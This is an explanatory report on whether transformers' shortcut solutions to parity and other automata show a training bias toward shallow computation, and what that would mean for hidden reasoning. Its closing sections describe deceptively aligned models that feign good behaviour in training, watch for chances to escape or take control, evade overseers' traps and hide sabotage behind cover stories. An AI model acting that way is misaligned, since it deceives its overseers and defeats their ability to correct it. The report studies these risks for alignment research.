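# Transformer shortcut learning as evidence for a speed prior

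## Sequential computation, transformer layers and the idea of a speed prior

Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models. When researchers train them on a step-by-step procedure, the trained network often skips the steps and reaches the same answers with a shallower calculation that handles many parts of the input at once. Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, take this as a sign that training favours fast computation, a tendency they call a speed prior. Some of them infer that training would also discourage long, hidden reasoning inside a network. Parity is the simplest task that shows both kinds of calculation.

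### Parity, computed in two ways

The parity task is to determine whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. A person can solve it with one bit of memory, which starts at 0 for "even". She reads the string from left to right and flips the bit at each 1. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 1, the bit ends at 1, so the number of 1s is odd. Each value of the bit depends on the one before it, so a person using this method must compute the values in order.

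She can also ignore the order of the symbols, count the 1s and take the remainder after dividing by 2. There are five 1s, and five leaves a remainder of 1. The two methods agree at every point along the string:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Memory bit after flipping | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
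| Count of 1s so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Count's remainder after dividing by 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Several helpers can share the work of counting, an advantage that is not in the table. Four of them add neighbouring pairs of symbols and get 1, 2, 1 and 1. Two more add those results in pairs and get 3 and 2, and a last one adds those to get 5. Eight symbols take three rounds of addition, and 1,024 symbols would take ten, while the flipping method needs 1,024 steps.

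The parallel method reduces serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations in which each needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) formalizes this by representing a calculation as a circuit of simple operations. Serial depth is then the longest path from an input to an output in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that does the calculation. Total computation is the number of operations, whether or not they run in parallel, and the parallel method can increase it while reducing serial depth. For the final answer on eight bits, both methods take eight operations, since flipping takes eight flips and counting takes seven additions and one remainder. But if the task requires the running answer at all eight positions, and each position adds up its own stretch of the string,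 counting takes 28 additions and eight remainders, while flipping still takes eight operations.

### What a transformer layer does

A transformer breaks its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single symbols, and holds a list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the sequence. Each layer updates these vectors in two stages. In the attention stage, each position receives a weighted average of information from itself and, in language models, from the positions before it. A small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms the vector at each position separately. The layer adds the results to the vectors it received and passes the updated vectors to the next layer.

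To compute its output at position 8, a transformer layer needs the previous layer's vectors at positions 1 to 8, but not its own output at position 7. The hardware can therefore compute all positions in a layer together, but it must compute the layers in order because each one takes the previous layer's output as input. A recurrent neural network, an older design, reads one symbol at a time and updates a stored state, which suits the flipping method. Its chain of dependent steps grows with the length of the sequence.

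*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explains how a transformer can implement both solutions to parity. In the sequential version, the first layer computes the memory bit after one symbol, the second layer after two, and so on, so a string of eight bits takes about eight layers and a string of 100 bits about 100. The parallel version needs a single layer. Attention gives equal weight to every symbol so far, which yields the share of 1s, five eighths in the example. At a known position, the share determines the count, and the MLP computes the count's remainder when divided by two.

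Designers choose a transformer's number of layers before training. This number limits the serial depth of a forward pass, which is one run of an input through all the layers, and that limit is the network's depth budget. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* lists 78 layers for GLM-5.2, a recent model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese* guesses that frontier models have around 100. Inputs, by contrast, can be many thousands of tokens long.

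A longer input does very little to enlarge the budget. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the serial depth of one forward pass through a standard transformer, counted in elementary operations, as roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where L is the number of layers, d the length of the vector at each position, S the number of tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ round up to a whole number. The logarithms come from sums, which a circuit can add up in rounds as the helpers did above. With vectors of length 4,096, going from 1,024 tokens to 131,072 raises the sum in brackets from 75 to 82, about 9%. A procedure with one step per token would meanwhile have become 128 times longer. Only L makes a large difference.

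Two techniques loosen the limit on serial computation. A model can write out intermediate results as text, its chain of thought. Each new token comes from another forward pass that takes the earlier text as input, so the model can take as many serial steps as it has room to write. A looped transformer instead sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it produces any text. Sheffield and colleagues count the depth of such a network as the depth of one loop times the number of loops, so two passes through 60 layers are as deep as one pass through 120. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* that OpenAI has used looping in part of its Astra model. OpenAI has not published the details, but its chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.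 Looping makes the limit easier to raise, and in designs that vary the number of loops, the limit can differ between inputs.

### Semiautomata and shortcuts

Parity belongs to a large family of procedures. A semiautomaton is a machine with finitely many states that moves to a new state with each input symbol. It consists of a set of states, a set of input symbols and a transition function δ, and it follows the rule

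q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t),

where σ_t is the symbol at step t and q_t the state after that step. For parity the states are "even" and "odd", and δ swaps them whenever the symbol is 1. Running such a machine one symbol at a time is a convenient model of sequential computation, because each state comes from the last one and the researcher knows exactly what every intermediate result should be.

In most semiautomata, the final state depends on the order of the inputs as well as how many there are of each. For example, one machine has a marker that starts in the leftmost of three cells in a row, with a wall at each end, and its inputs are "move left" and "move right". "Left, right" leaves the marker in the middle cell, since the wall blocks the first move, while "right, left" returns it to the leftmost cell. Any parallel method for this machine therefore has to account for order. Liu and colleagues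 proved that parallel methods exist for every semiautomaton, and in their experiments transformers learned shallow solutions to all the machines they tried.

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives the same answers as the sequential algorithm with far fewer layers than there are steps. Formally, the depth must grow more slowly than the number of steps T as sequences get longer. That condition alone would allow some uninteresting solutions. A shallow network could store the answer for every possible input, which takes 256 entries for strings of eight bits but about 10³⁰ for strings of 100. It could also process the input in chunks, with ten layers that each cover ten steps of a 100-step procedure using a stored result for every possible chunk. Liu and colleagues exclude both by requiring that the network's width, the amount of parallel work in each layer, grow no faster than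 a polynomial in the length of the sequence and the size of the machine. The remaining solutions exploit some structure in the task, as counting does for parity.

The machine-learning literature also uses "shortcut" for a solution that relies on a spurious cue, which this report calls a statistical shortcut. Suppose that every training string with an odd number of 1s happened to end in a 1, and every other string in a 0. A network could then score perfectly in training by reading the last symbol, but it would fail on strings that break this pattern. Counting the 1s and taking the remainder is correct for every string. In practice, though, a half-learned shortcut of this kind can turn into a statistical one, as Liu and colleagues point out. If no training string contained eight 1s, the MLP was not trained to map eight to even, and the network may get such strings wrong. The flipping method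 avoids this problem because it never forms a count.

The flipping method and the counting method fit the training data equally well, so the data don't determine which one a trained network learns. The inductive bias of training is whatever makes it settle on one of several solutions that fit equally well. This bias may come from the architecture, the starting values of the network's weights or gradient descent, which trains the network by adjusting its weights in small steps that reduce its error.

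### Speed priors and internal search

In statistics, a prior is a weighting of hypotheses before the evidence comes in. A speed prior weights programs, and among those that fit the data it favours the ones that need less computation. The term first named a formal construction from 2000 and entered alignment research much later. Computation can be measured as serial depth or as total operations, and the parity example shows that these two measures can favour different programs. Developers could build a speed prior into training by penalising computation, but the claim about transformers is that ordinary training already acts as though it contained one. This isn't obvious, because a standard transformer performs the arithmetic of all its layers on every input, so a 12-layer network that solves parity in its first layer runs no faster than one that uses all 12.

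Alignment researchers care about the question because a network might search internally for ways to reach a goal its developers did not intend, and behave well during training because its search found that behaving well would get it through. In internal search, a network represents candidate actions or outcomes, evaluates them and selects one. A chess network that searched would represent several possible moves, work out what each leads to, score the results and play the best, whereas one that did not search might map familiar patterns on the board directly to good moves.

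Such a network would have to do extra computation. *Deception I ain't got time for that*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, gives examples such as making deceptive plans, checking whether training is over and manipulating the training process. None of this improves performance on the training tasks, so a training process that prefers programs with low average computation should be less likely to select such a network. But if the prior counts only the task that requires the most computation, a program can plot during easier tasks without penalty, and the post acknowledges that this kind of prior does not favour the honest program. Another post on the forum, *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, describes the hope that a speed prior might "squeeze out" deceptive thinking, as well as the counterargument that, with enough varied tasks, a speed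 prior may itself favour systems that search for algorithms.

If gradient descent learns a shallow algorithm for parity instead of a sequential one, perhaps it would also favour solutions that avoid long chains of hidden planning. This inference holds only if internal search needs the serial depth that shortcuts save. Scoring a thousand candidate moves in parallel takes a lot of total computation but little serial depth, while looking ten moves ahead may take a lot of depth because each position depends on the last. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that low-depth circuits cannot solve planning problems in general, if widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold, and they expect a network of limited depth to struggle to do much planning in a single forward pass. This limit on shallow networks leaves room for small searches, and it does not show that training would avoid planning in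 a network with depth to spare.

### Three explanations of a learned shortcut

Suppose a researcher trains a transformer on strings of 100 bits and finds that the network counts instead of flipping a bit 100 times. There are at least three possible reasons.

The networks may have learned shortcuts because they were too shallow for the sequential algorithm. At one step per layer, a 16-layer network cannot perform 100 steps, so if it solves the task in one forward pass, it must use a shortcut. Much of the original evidence comes from networks this shallow. Liu and colleagues trained networks of 1 to 16 layers on sequences of 100 symbols. If this explanation is right, the shortcuts result from limited depth and are not evidence of a preference for fast algorithms, and a network of 120 layers could well learn the sequential algorithm.

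Alternatively, the sequential algorithm may have fit within the network's layers, and training settled on counting because counting takes less computation. This is the speed prior explanation. It predicts that networks keep learning shortcuts when they have layers to spare, and that among several solutions a network could learn, training tends to find the one that needs less computation, by whichever measure defines the prior.

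Alternatively, the network may have had room for the sequential algorithm, but training could not find it. Gradient descent moves by small adjustments, and a 100-layer sequential computation gives the right answer only once nearly all its steps are in place. This account also predicts shortcuts in deep networks, so adding layers does not distinguish it from a speed prior, but changing the training might. A researcher could train the network on the correct intermediate states as well as the final answer, or start it from weights that already carry out the sequential algorithm. If the network then kept using that algorithm, the earlier shortcut would look like a failure to find it. If it drifted back to counting, a preference for faster computation would be more plausible.

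Limited depth, difficulty in training and a preference for less computation can operate together, in a mixture that may differ from task to task, but they have different consequences for hidden reasoning. Limited depth restricts serial planning within one forward pass until someone adds layers or loops. A better training method may remove a difficulty in training. Only a preference for less computation would still discourage computationally intensive internal search in a network that had room for it and a way to learn it.

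## What the automata experiments found

Much of the argument about speed priors comes from experiments in which Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers to simulate semiautomata. They also worked out parallel algorithms such networks could be using and tested where the trained networks fail.

The formal definition of a shortcut concerns how depth grows with sequence length, which can't be measured in a single trained network because its depth is fixed. In the experiments, "learned a shortcut" therefore means that a network gave the right answers with far fewer layers than there were steps.

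### Combining steps in blocks

The sequential algorithm tracks one state and updates it at each step. The general parallel method works out what a block of steps would do to every possible state, then merges blocks. For example, suppose the marker is in a row of three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the left, with a wall at each end. A move right takes the marker from cell 1 to cell 2 or from cell 2 to cell 3, and leaves it in cell 3 if it is already there. The list 2 3 3 records where the marker ends up from each starting cell. The list for a move left is 1 1 2.

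Two lists combine into one. "Right, then left" takes a marker in cell 1 to cell 2 and back, and a marker in cell 2 to cell 3 and back. A marker in cell 3 bumps into the wall and then moves to cell 2. The combined list is 1 2 2. Suppose the eight moves are right, left, right, left, right, right, right, left:

| Block length | Lists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 3 3, 1 1 2, 2 3 3, 1 1 2, 2 3 3, 2 3 3, 2 3 3, 1 1 2 |
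| 2 | Steps 1–2: 1 2 2; steps 3–4: 1 2 2; steps 5–6: 3 3 3; steps 7–8: 1 2 2 |
| 4 | Steps 1–4: 1 2 2; steps 5–8: 2 2 2 |
| 8 | Steps 1–8: 2 2 2 |

For instance, the list for steps 5 to 8 comes from sending every cell to 3 and then cell 3 to 2. The marker started in cell 1, so the final list puts it in cell 2, after three rounds instead of eight steps. Moving the marker one step at a time gives the same answer, taking it through cells 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 2.

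This works for any semiautomaton because the grouping of the steps doesn't affect the result as long as their order stays the same. That property is called associativity, and the method is called the associative algorithm. In the transformer version that Liu and colleagues built, each layer performs one round. At every position, one attention head fetches the list for the block that ends there. A second head fetches the list for the block just before it, which ends one position back in the first layer, two back in the second and four back in the third. The MLP then merges the two lists. All positions do this at once, so after three layers the network has the running answer at each of the eight positions. For T steps it needs log₂ T layers, rounded up, so 100 steps need seven. The MLP's width grows with the square of the number of states.

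### A two-layer solution for a row of cells

Transformers can simulate some machines with even fewer layers. Parity needs only one layer, and Liu and colleagues found an algorithm for the row of cells that uses two attention layers regardless of the number of cells or steps.

Only the walls make this machine harder than counting. Without them, the marker's position would be its starting cell plus the number of moves right minus the number of moves left. The algorithm keeps this running total as though there were no walls, finds the last time the marker was at a wall, and adds up the moves since then. The difficulty is to find that moment without following the marker. For the same eight moves:

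| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | right | left | right | left | right | right | right | left |
| Running total, ignoring walls | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Actual cell | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The algorithm works backward from the last step until it has found as many different totals as there are cells, here three. Steps 5 to 8 are enough, because their totals include 1, 2 and 3. The lowest total comes at step 5 and the highest at step 7. Because the highest came later, the marker was at the right-hand wall at step 7. If the lowest had come later, the marker would have been at the left-hand wall at that step. The marker has moved one cell left since step 7, so it is now in cell 2.

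The rule works because the total rose by two from its lowest point to its highest and stayed within that range in between. In a row of three cells, a stretch of moves like this ends at the right-hand wall, whichever cell it started in.

In the transformer version, the first layer computes the running total by attending equally to all earlier moves, as in parity. Each head in the second layer attends to the most recent position whose total differed from the current one by a particular amount, and the MLP uses the results to locate the wall. To do this, the MLP must become deeper or much wider as the row gets longer, unless the network has a built-in operation for taking a maximum.

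Some trained networks contained heads that fit this description. In four-layer networks trained on a row of cells, Liu and colleagues found first-layer heads that spread their attention evenly, and last-layer heads that concentrated on steps when the marker was at a wall and ignored everything before those steps. This is the paper's most direct evidence about what a network had learned, but it does not independently confirm the theory. Liu, Ash and colleagues say in their 2023 slides, *Thinking Fast with Transformers*, that they extracted the algorithm from the attention patterns, and remark that GPT had solved the puzzle before they did. They also caution that attention patterns are hard to interpret.

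### Nineteen machines and up to 16 layers

The 19 semiautomata ranged from parity to a task with 120 states. Nine were counters, such as one that keeps a sum modulo 7 and one that keeps several parities side by side. Two were rows of four and nine cells, and one tracked which nested brackets were still open. In the other seven, every input can be undone but the order of inputs matters. In one, a car drives around a circle of four positions and can make U-turns. The hardest were permutation composition tasks, in which the network tracks the order of some objects as they are rearranged. S5, the version with five objects, has 120 possible orders, and each input was one of eight rearrangements.

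Liu and colleagues trained transformers modelled on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at every depth from 1 to 16 layers, with eight attention heads per layer and vectors of length 512. The inputs were random sequences of 100 symbols, and the networks were trained to give the correct state at every position, not just the last. The main text gives at most a million training sequences, while the appendix gives between 600,000 and five million, depending on the task. Either number is a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorized the answers.

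For each machine and depth, Liu and colleagues trained 20 networks and reported the best one, since they wanted to know whether training could find a shortcut at all. Its accuracy on new sequences of the same kind exceeded 99% on all 19 machines, given enough layers. The table shows this best-of-20 accuracy, in percent, for six of them:

| Machine | States | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
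|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row of nine cells | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 2 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 100 |
| Car on a circle | 8 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Five objects, rearrangements equal to an even number of swaps (A5) | 60 | 23.1 | 46.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Four objects (S4) | 24 | 17.6 | 27.1 | 72.5 | 99.9 |
| Five objects (S5) | 120 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 51.8 | 99.9 |

The best runs overstate typical performance. With eight layers, the best parity network scored 99.7%, but the median one scored 84.9%. Accuracy was also measured per position, not per sequence. A network that was right at 99% of positions, with errors scattered at random, would get every position right in only about 37% of 100-position sequences.

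More complicated machines generally needed more layers. Liu and colleagues explain in their slides that the car is easy for a shallow network because it can be solved with two counts, one after the other. The first finds whether the number of U-turns so far is odd or even, which gives the car's direction. The second adds up the drives, subtracting those made while the car faces the other way, and the remainder after dividing by 4 gives its position. Permutation composition has no such simple method, and the best S5 network first passed 99% at 13 layers.

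However, the depths the networks needed match the theory only loosely. The associative algorithm needs seven layers for 100 steps, so the S5 networks either used a method that needs more layers or had trouble finding the seven-layer one. S4 also took 13 layers, although in theory a network can solve it at a depth that does not grow with sequence length, whereas S5 probably has no such solution. A4, the version of A5 with four objects, took ten layers to pass 99%, while A5, which contains A4, took seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger machine may be easier to learn because its labels carry more information about each step.

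### Why the learned solutions break

All these test sequences came from the same distribution as the training data. To test other distributions, Liu and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on parity with strings of 40 symbols, in which 0 and 1 were equally likely, then tested them on strings with different shares of 1s. Accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half in either direction. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent neural network, stayed at 100% throughout.

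Counting would explain the difference, because a network that counts can fail on counts that were rare or absent in training. Random strings of 40 symbols usually contain close to 20 ones. If 90% of the symbols are 1s, a typical string contains 36, and only about one in 11 million training strings contains 36 or more. A network that uses the flipping method has only four cases to learn, one for each combination of memory bit and symbol, and every training string contains many examples of them.

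Liu and colleagues checked this explanation by sorting test strings by the number of 1s. Accuracy was highest near the counts common in training and fell with distance from them, as the counting explanation predicts. It fell further for low counts than for high ones, which that explanation alone does not predict. They suggested that the networks had also learned to link counts to positions, because in training a low count usually appears early in a string. When they randomly shifted the position numbers during training, accuracy on low counts improved a lot.

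More training data would not completely fix the problem. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a limit for a network that attends to the string once and then classifies the result with one layer of h hidden units. Each additional 1 switches the correct answer between odd and even, so the network's output has to keep changing direction, but each hidden unit can add only one bend. Once strings are longer than h + 1 symbols, no setting of the weights gives the right answer for all of them, so a network with 40 hidden units has a limit of 41 symbols. Liu and colleagues propose using a periodic function such as a sine inside the MLP, since it alternates forever.

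Longer sequences cause a similar failure. Liu and colleagues trained networks on sequences of 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 8 to 128, for parity and for nested brackets. The LSTM made no mistakes, but the transformers' accuracy fell sharply beyond length 40, partly because they had not been trained on position numbers above 40. Randomly shifting positions by up to 400 during training improved accuracy considerably, as did removing position information, but neither made it perfect.

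Later studies have found the same weakness. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), transformers tested on strings two to three times the maximum training length were at least 93.8% accurate on a counting task and 96.8% on a majority task. They did much worse on parity, and on its harder versions they no longer reached 100% even at the training lengths. This fits the idea that networks can learn to count in a way that carries over to longer strings, but have trouble turning the count into "odd" or "even".

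*What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compares a seven-layer transformer with one that applies a single layer once for each step. Both networks tracked a series of swaps perfectly at the training lengths. On longer series of 11 to 19 swaps, the repeated layer got 90.6% of the answers completely right and the seven-layer network got 28.1%. The repeated layer's advantage disappeared at 40 to 80 swaps, so learning a step-by-step procedure does not guarantee good results at every length.

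Attention can fail as well as counting. In follow-up work that their slides describe, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on a one-bit memory task, in which the network reads a sequence of "write", "ignore" and "read" instructions and has to recall the last bit written. Two layers with one attention head each are enough to solve it. But the trained transformers made occasional errors when sequences had more or fewer "ignore" instructions than in training, because attention sometimes picked out the wrong earlier symbol. One-layer LSTMs made no errors on these sequences. Adding examples of the unusual sequences to the training data was the most effective remedy.

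These errors are a practical drawback and also evidence about which algorithm a network learned. If the parity networks had been flipping a bit for each 1, the share of 1s should have made little difference to their accuracy. The evidence is indirect, though, because it comes from the pattern of mistakes rather than from examining the calculation inside the network.

### Writing out the intermediate states

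Liu and colleagues also got a shallow transformer to compute sequentially by giving it a scratchpad, an early form of chain of thought. The network's input alternated between symbols and states, with each symbol followed by the resulting state. It was trained on the correct states, but at test time it generated each state itself and read it back in the next forward pass. Each prediction therefore required only one application of the transition rule, and 100 steps took 100 passes.

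On longer sequences, networks with only a scratchpad did no better than networks without one. Liu and colleagues explain that a network can ignore the written states and compute the answer from the symbols with the same shortcut as before. They therefore added a recency bias, which makes attention give nearby tokens more weight than distant ones. A network limited to the latest symbol and the latest state has to work step by step, and a recency bias is a milder form of that restriction. With both changes, transformers kept perfect accuracy on parity when the share of 1s changed and when the strings grew longer, as the LSTM did, but they lost the speed advantage of the parallel method.

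This is the only experiment in the paper in which the same network could have learned either algorithm, and training does not seem to have produced the step-by-step one without the recency bias. That could indicate a preference for the parallel algorithm. But a network using the step-by-step algorithm might also fail on longer sequences if it found the previous state by its position number, because it would lose track of that state at positions that never occurred in training. A recency bias would fix that problem too. The errors are not enough to tell which explanation is right without examining the networks' internals.

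Later theory supports the method. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve parity when the training data includes the intermediate states. A network this shallow can therefore learn the sequential algorithm if it can spread the steps over many forward passes.

### What the design cannot show

Without the scratchpad, none of these networks had enough layers to run the sequential algorithm, not even the eight-layer ones trained on 40 symbols. Their success therefore shows that training can find a shallower method, but not that it favors such a method over the sequential one.

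Success at a given depth does not identify the algorithm either. A 16-layer network could use four layers to combine the 100 moves into blocks of 16, as in the associative algorithm, then process the seven resulting blocks one at a time, using 11 layers in total. This method's depth would grow in proportion to sequence length, so it would not meet the formal definition of a shortcut, but at 100 steps it would look just like one. Liu and colleagues reported results at a single length and did not try to determine whether the learned solutions have a fixed depth or one that grows with the logarithm of the length.

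*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* does not claim that the trained networks carry out the algorithms in its proofs, and it reports interpreting only a few simple models. The clearest case is the row of cells, where some heads detect the walls. For parity, the evidence is the pattern of errors. The paper gives no account of the algorithm learned for S5, the hardest machine. According to *Sequential Group Composition* (2026), it is still an open question when training leads transformers to shortcuts that exploit a machine's algebraic structure, as counting does for parity, rather than to composing the steps in sequence or in blocks.

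## The view that shortcuts reveal a bias toward shallow computation

A fairer test than the automata experiments would use networks with more layers than their task requires. In 2022, a commenter on a review of the speed prior on the discussion site LessWrong pointed to research on such networks. According to the comment, stochastic gradient descent, which calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of the training data, already has a bias toward minimal depth. If so, the shortcuts would be one case of a general tendency rather than a product of small networks.

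The commenter cited three studies of image classifiers and simple feedforward networks, which used different methods on networks of one to 200 layers. A speed prior needs a way to compare how much computation different settings of the weights use, but a standard network runs all its layers on every input. If the commenter is right, the studies also help with this problem, because the number of layers that do useful work could serve as the measure.

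### Layers that a network can do without

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for the layer by which a classifier has determined its answer. At each layer, they averaged the vectors of each class's training images to get a class centre, then assigned every image to the class with the nearest centre and counted the mistakes. The effective depth is the first layer at which the error rate of this rule is at or below a chosen tolerance. For example, if the tolerance is 1% and the rule mislabels 3% of the images at layer 4 and 0.8% at layer 5, the effective depth is five, however many layers follow.

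Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, on three standard datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), items of clothing (Fashion MNIST) and small colour photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). On the photographs, networks with eight or more hidden layers separated the training images almost perfectly from the eighth layer onward. Galanti and colleagues describe such networks as effectively seven layers deep. Across all three datasets and five random starting points, making the networks deeper hardly changed their effective depth or their accuracy on new images. In one set of networks trained on the photographs, going from 16 layers to 20 lowered the error from 26.6% to 26.5%.

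Effective depth increased when the task became harder. Galanti and colleagues gave some images random labels, which a network can only memorize. At a tolerance of 1%, a ten-layer network trained on the digits had an effective depth of five with correct labels and ten with 2% of the labels randomized. The tolerance explains part of this jump. A layer that classified every digit correctly would disagree with nearly all the random labels, so its error would be close to 2% and would exceed the tolerance until the network had memorized the exceptions. On the photographs the change was smaller, from five layers to six at a tolerance of 2%, with 10% or 25% of the labels randomized. A bias toward minimal depth would produce this pattern, in which the number of layers a network uses depends on the data and little on the number available.

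Effective depth marks the layer where the answer becomes available, but computation does not quite stop there. The later layers of these networks still had to pass the answer along, and in deeper networks the images of each class clustered more tightly around their centre. Galanti and colleagues found that effective depth levels off as layers are added, but they note that this level is not necessarily the lowest that would work.

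Veit, Wilber and Belongie, in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted layers from trained networks to see how much each one mattered. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to the vector it received, as transformer layers do, so information can bypass a block unchanged. They trained a 110-layer residual network, with its layers grouped into 54 blocks, on CIFAR-10 and then removed one block at a time. No deletion noticeably changed the error, apart from a modest effect for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution. Even with ten blocks removed, the error was only around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. Removing any single layer from a 15-layer network without these bypasses reduced its performance to the level of guessing. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, also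 tolerated deletions.

Deleting a block would ruin a step-by-step algorithm. Suppose a network computes the parity of 54 symbols by handling one symbol in each block. If one block is deleted, the network skips a symbol. In a random string that symbol is a 1 half the time, which makes the final answer wrong, so accuracy would drop to 50%, no better than guessing. The residual networks did not depend on a chain of this kind.

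Veit and colleagues explain the resilience by tracing routes through the network. Information can go through each block or around it, so three blocks give eight routes and 54 blocks give 2⁵⁴, about 18 million billion. Removing a block leaves half of them intact. Most routes are also much shorter than the network, with more than 95% passing through 19 to 35 of the 54 blocks. The routes are a way of picturing the calculation and not separate programs, because each block transforms the sum of everything that reaches it.

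A network may benefit from having many layers even if it still works without any one of them. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that residual networks perform better as they get deeper, and describe this as in tension with their finding. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against long chains of indispensable steps than evidence that layers do nothing.

### Why training might avoid long chains

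The third study suggests a possible mechanism. It concerns rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a layer's output can vary. A function that sends all its inputs to points on a single line has rank one. The identity function, which returns its input unchanged, has the highest rank possible. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2021), in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks*, used a continuous version called effective rank:

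ρ = −Σ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ,

where the σ̄ᵢ are a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches its independent directions, divided by their sum. Four equal values give an effective rank of about 1.39. If one value is 0.97 and the other three are 0.01 each, it is about 0.17, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction.

Multiplying many matrices tends to lower the rank of the product. If every layer shrinks one direction to 0.8 of its size and leaves another unchanged, the first direction shrinks to about 0.11 after ten layers and about 0.001 after 30, so the output loses almost all the information carried in that direction.

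Huh and colleagues drew 4,096 random settings of the weights for networks of various depths up to 16 layers, and found that the deeper networks tended to have outputs of lower effective rank even before training. When they trained networks to fit the data perfectly, the deeper ones still arrived at solutions of lower effective rank. The choice of optimizer made little difference, and the effect appeared even with random search, which does not use gradients. They conjecture that a larger share of weight settings produces low-rank outputs in deeper networks, so any search is more likely to end at such a setting.

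In another experiment, Huh and colleagues trained networks to reproduce linear functions with ranks from 1 to 64. Shallow networks did so perfectly, while deep ones did worse as depth and rank increased. They acknowledge that poor optimization might explain this, though they tried many training settings and knew of no method that would fix it.

The LessWrong commenter further argued that if a chain of many layers cannot represent high-rank functions, a network that has to preserve a lot of information must do its main computation in a short chain, so the bias toward low rank becomes a bias toward low depth. Huh and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Their claim is about the vectors in a network's last hidden layer, and they explicitly say that it does not extend to the simplicity of the function. The networks in these experiments also lacked the residual connections that let a transformer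 carry information past a layer unchanged. A low-rank bias also may not count against the sequential algorithm for parity, since each position only has to hold its own symbol and one memory bit.

Veit and colleagues' gradient measurements give a more direct reason to expect shallow solutions in networks with bypasses. They sampled routes of different lengths through the 54 blocks of a 110-layer network and measured how much of the training signal reached the input along each. The signal shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the route, and most of it came through routes 10 to 34 layers long. Training therefore adjusts short chains much more strongly than long ones. This favours shallow solutions because long chains get too little signal to learn from, not because they take more computation. The result supports the explanation that long chains are harder to train at least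 as well as it supports the speed prior.

Later work has traced much of the low-rank effect to weight decay, a setting that developers choose, which shrinks a network's weights slightly at each training step. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) shows that in infinitely deep networks, a penalty on squared weights, closely related to weight decay, creates a bias toward low-rank functions, and gives results suggesting that this extends to large finite depths. *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias* (2024) examines the tight clustering of classes that Galanti and colleagues observed. It shows that in an idealized network with the same kind of penalty, full clustering in every deep layer is not the best solution, and it constructs a better one whose rank grows only with the square root of the number of classes.

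Galanti, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *SGD with Weight Decay Secretly Minimizes the Ranks of Your Neural Networks*, find that weight decay is essential for the low-rank bias they study, and that smaller batches and higher learning rates strengthen it. They report that the bias has a noticeable but marginal effect on performance on new data. Their result concerns the rank of the weight matrices, while Huh and colleagues measured the vectors that networks produce, so it does not contradict the effect in untrained networks. It does weaken the claim that gradient descent by itself favours low rank. The 2022 experiments on minimal depth also used weight decay, so they leave open whether effective depth would level off without it. Weight decay penalizes large weights, which has no direct connection to the number of steps a network takes.

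### How a speed prior would discourage deception

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger calls a model deceptively aligned if it behaves well in training only so that it can do something else later. He borrows a comparison from researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a large business and must hire someone to run it. Some candidates want to help her and some want to please her. Others want to control the business for their own purposes, so they will do well in the interview.

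A deceptive model and an honest one can behave identically throughout training, so Hubinger concludes that inductive bias determines which one training produces. He gives the example of a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. Colour and shape fit the training data equally well, but when the colours are swapped, the model consistently classifies by colour.

The argument from speed starts from the extra reasoning a deceptive model must do beyond the training task. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* divides this reasoning into three kinds. The model must work out that doing well in training will serve its own long-term goal. It must check often and accurately enough whether it has a real opportunity to escape or take control, since its overseers may be setting traps. If it also sabotages their work, it must hide what it did and keep its cover story consistent.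 Carlsmith compares this to a murderer who has to invent an alibi and avoid contradicting himself, when an innocent person could simply remember where she was that night.

An honest model needs none of this reasoning, so a preference for less computation would favour it.

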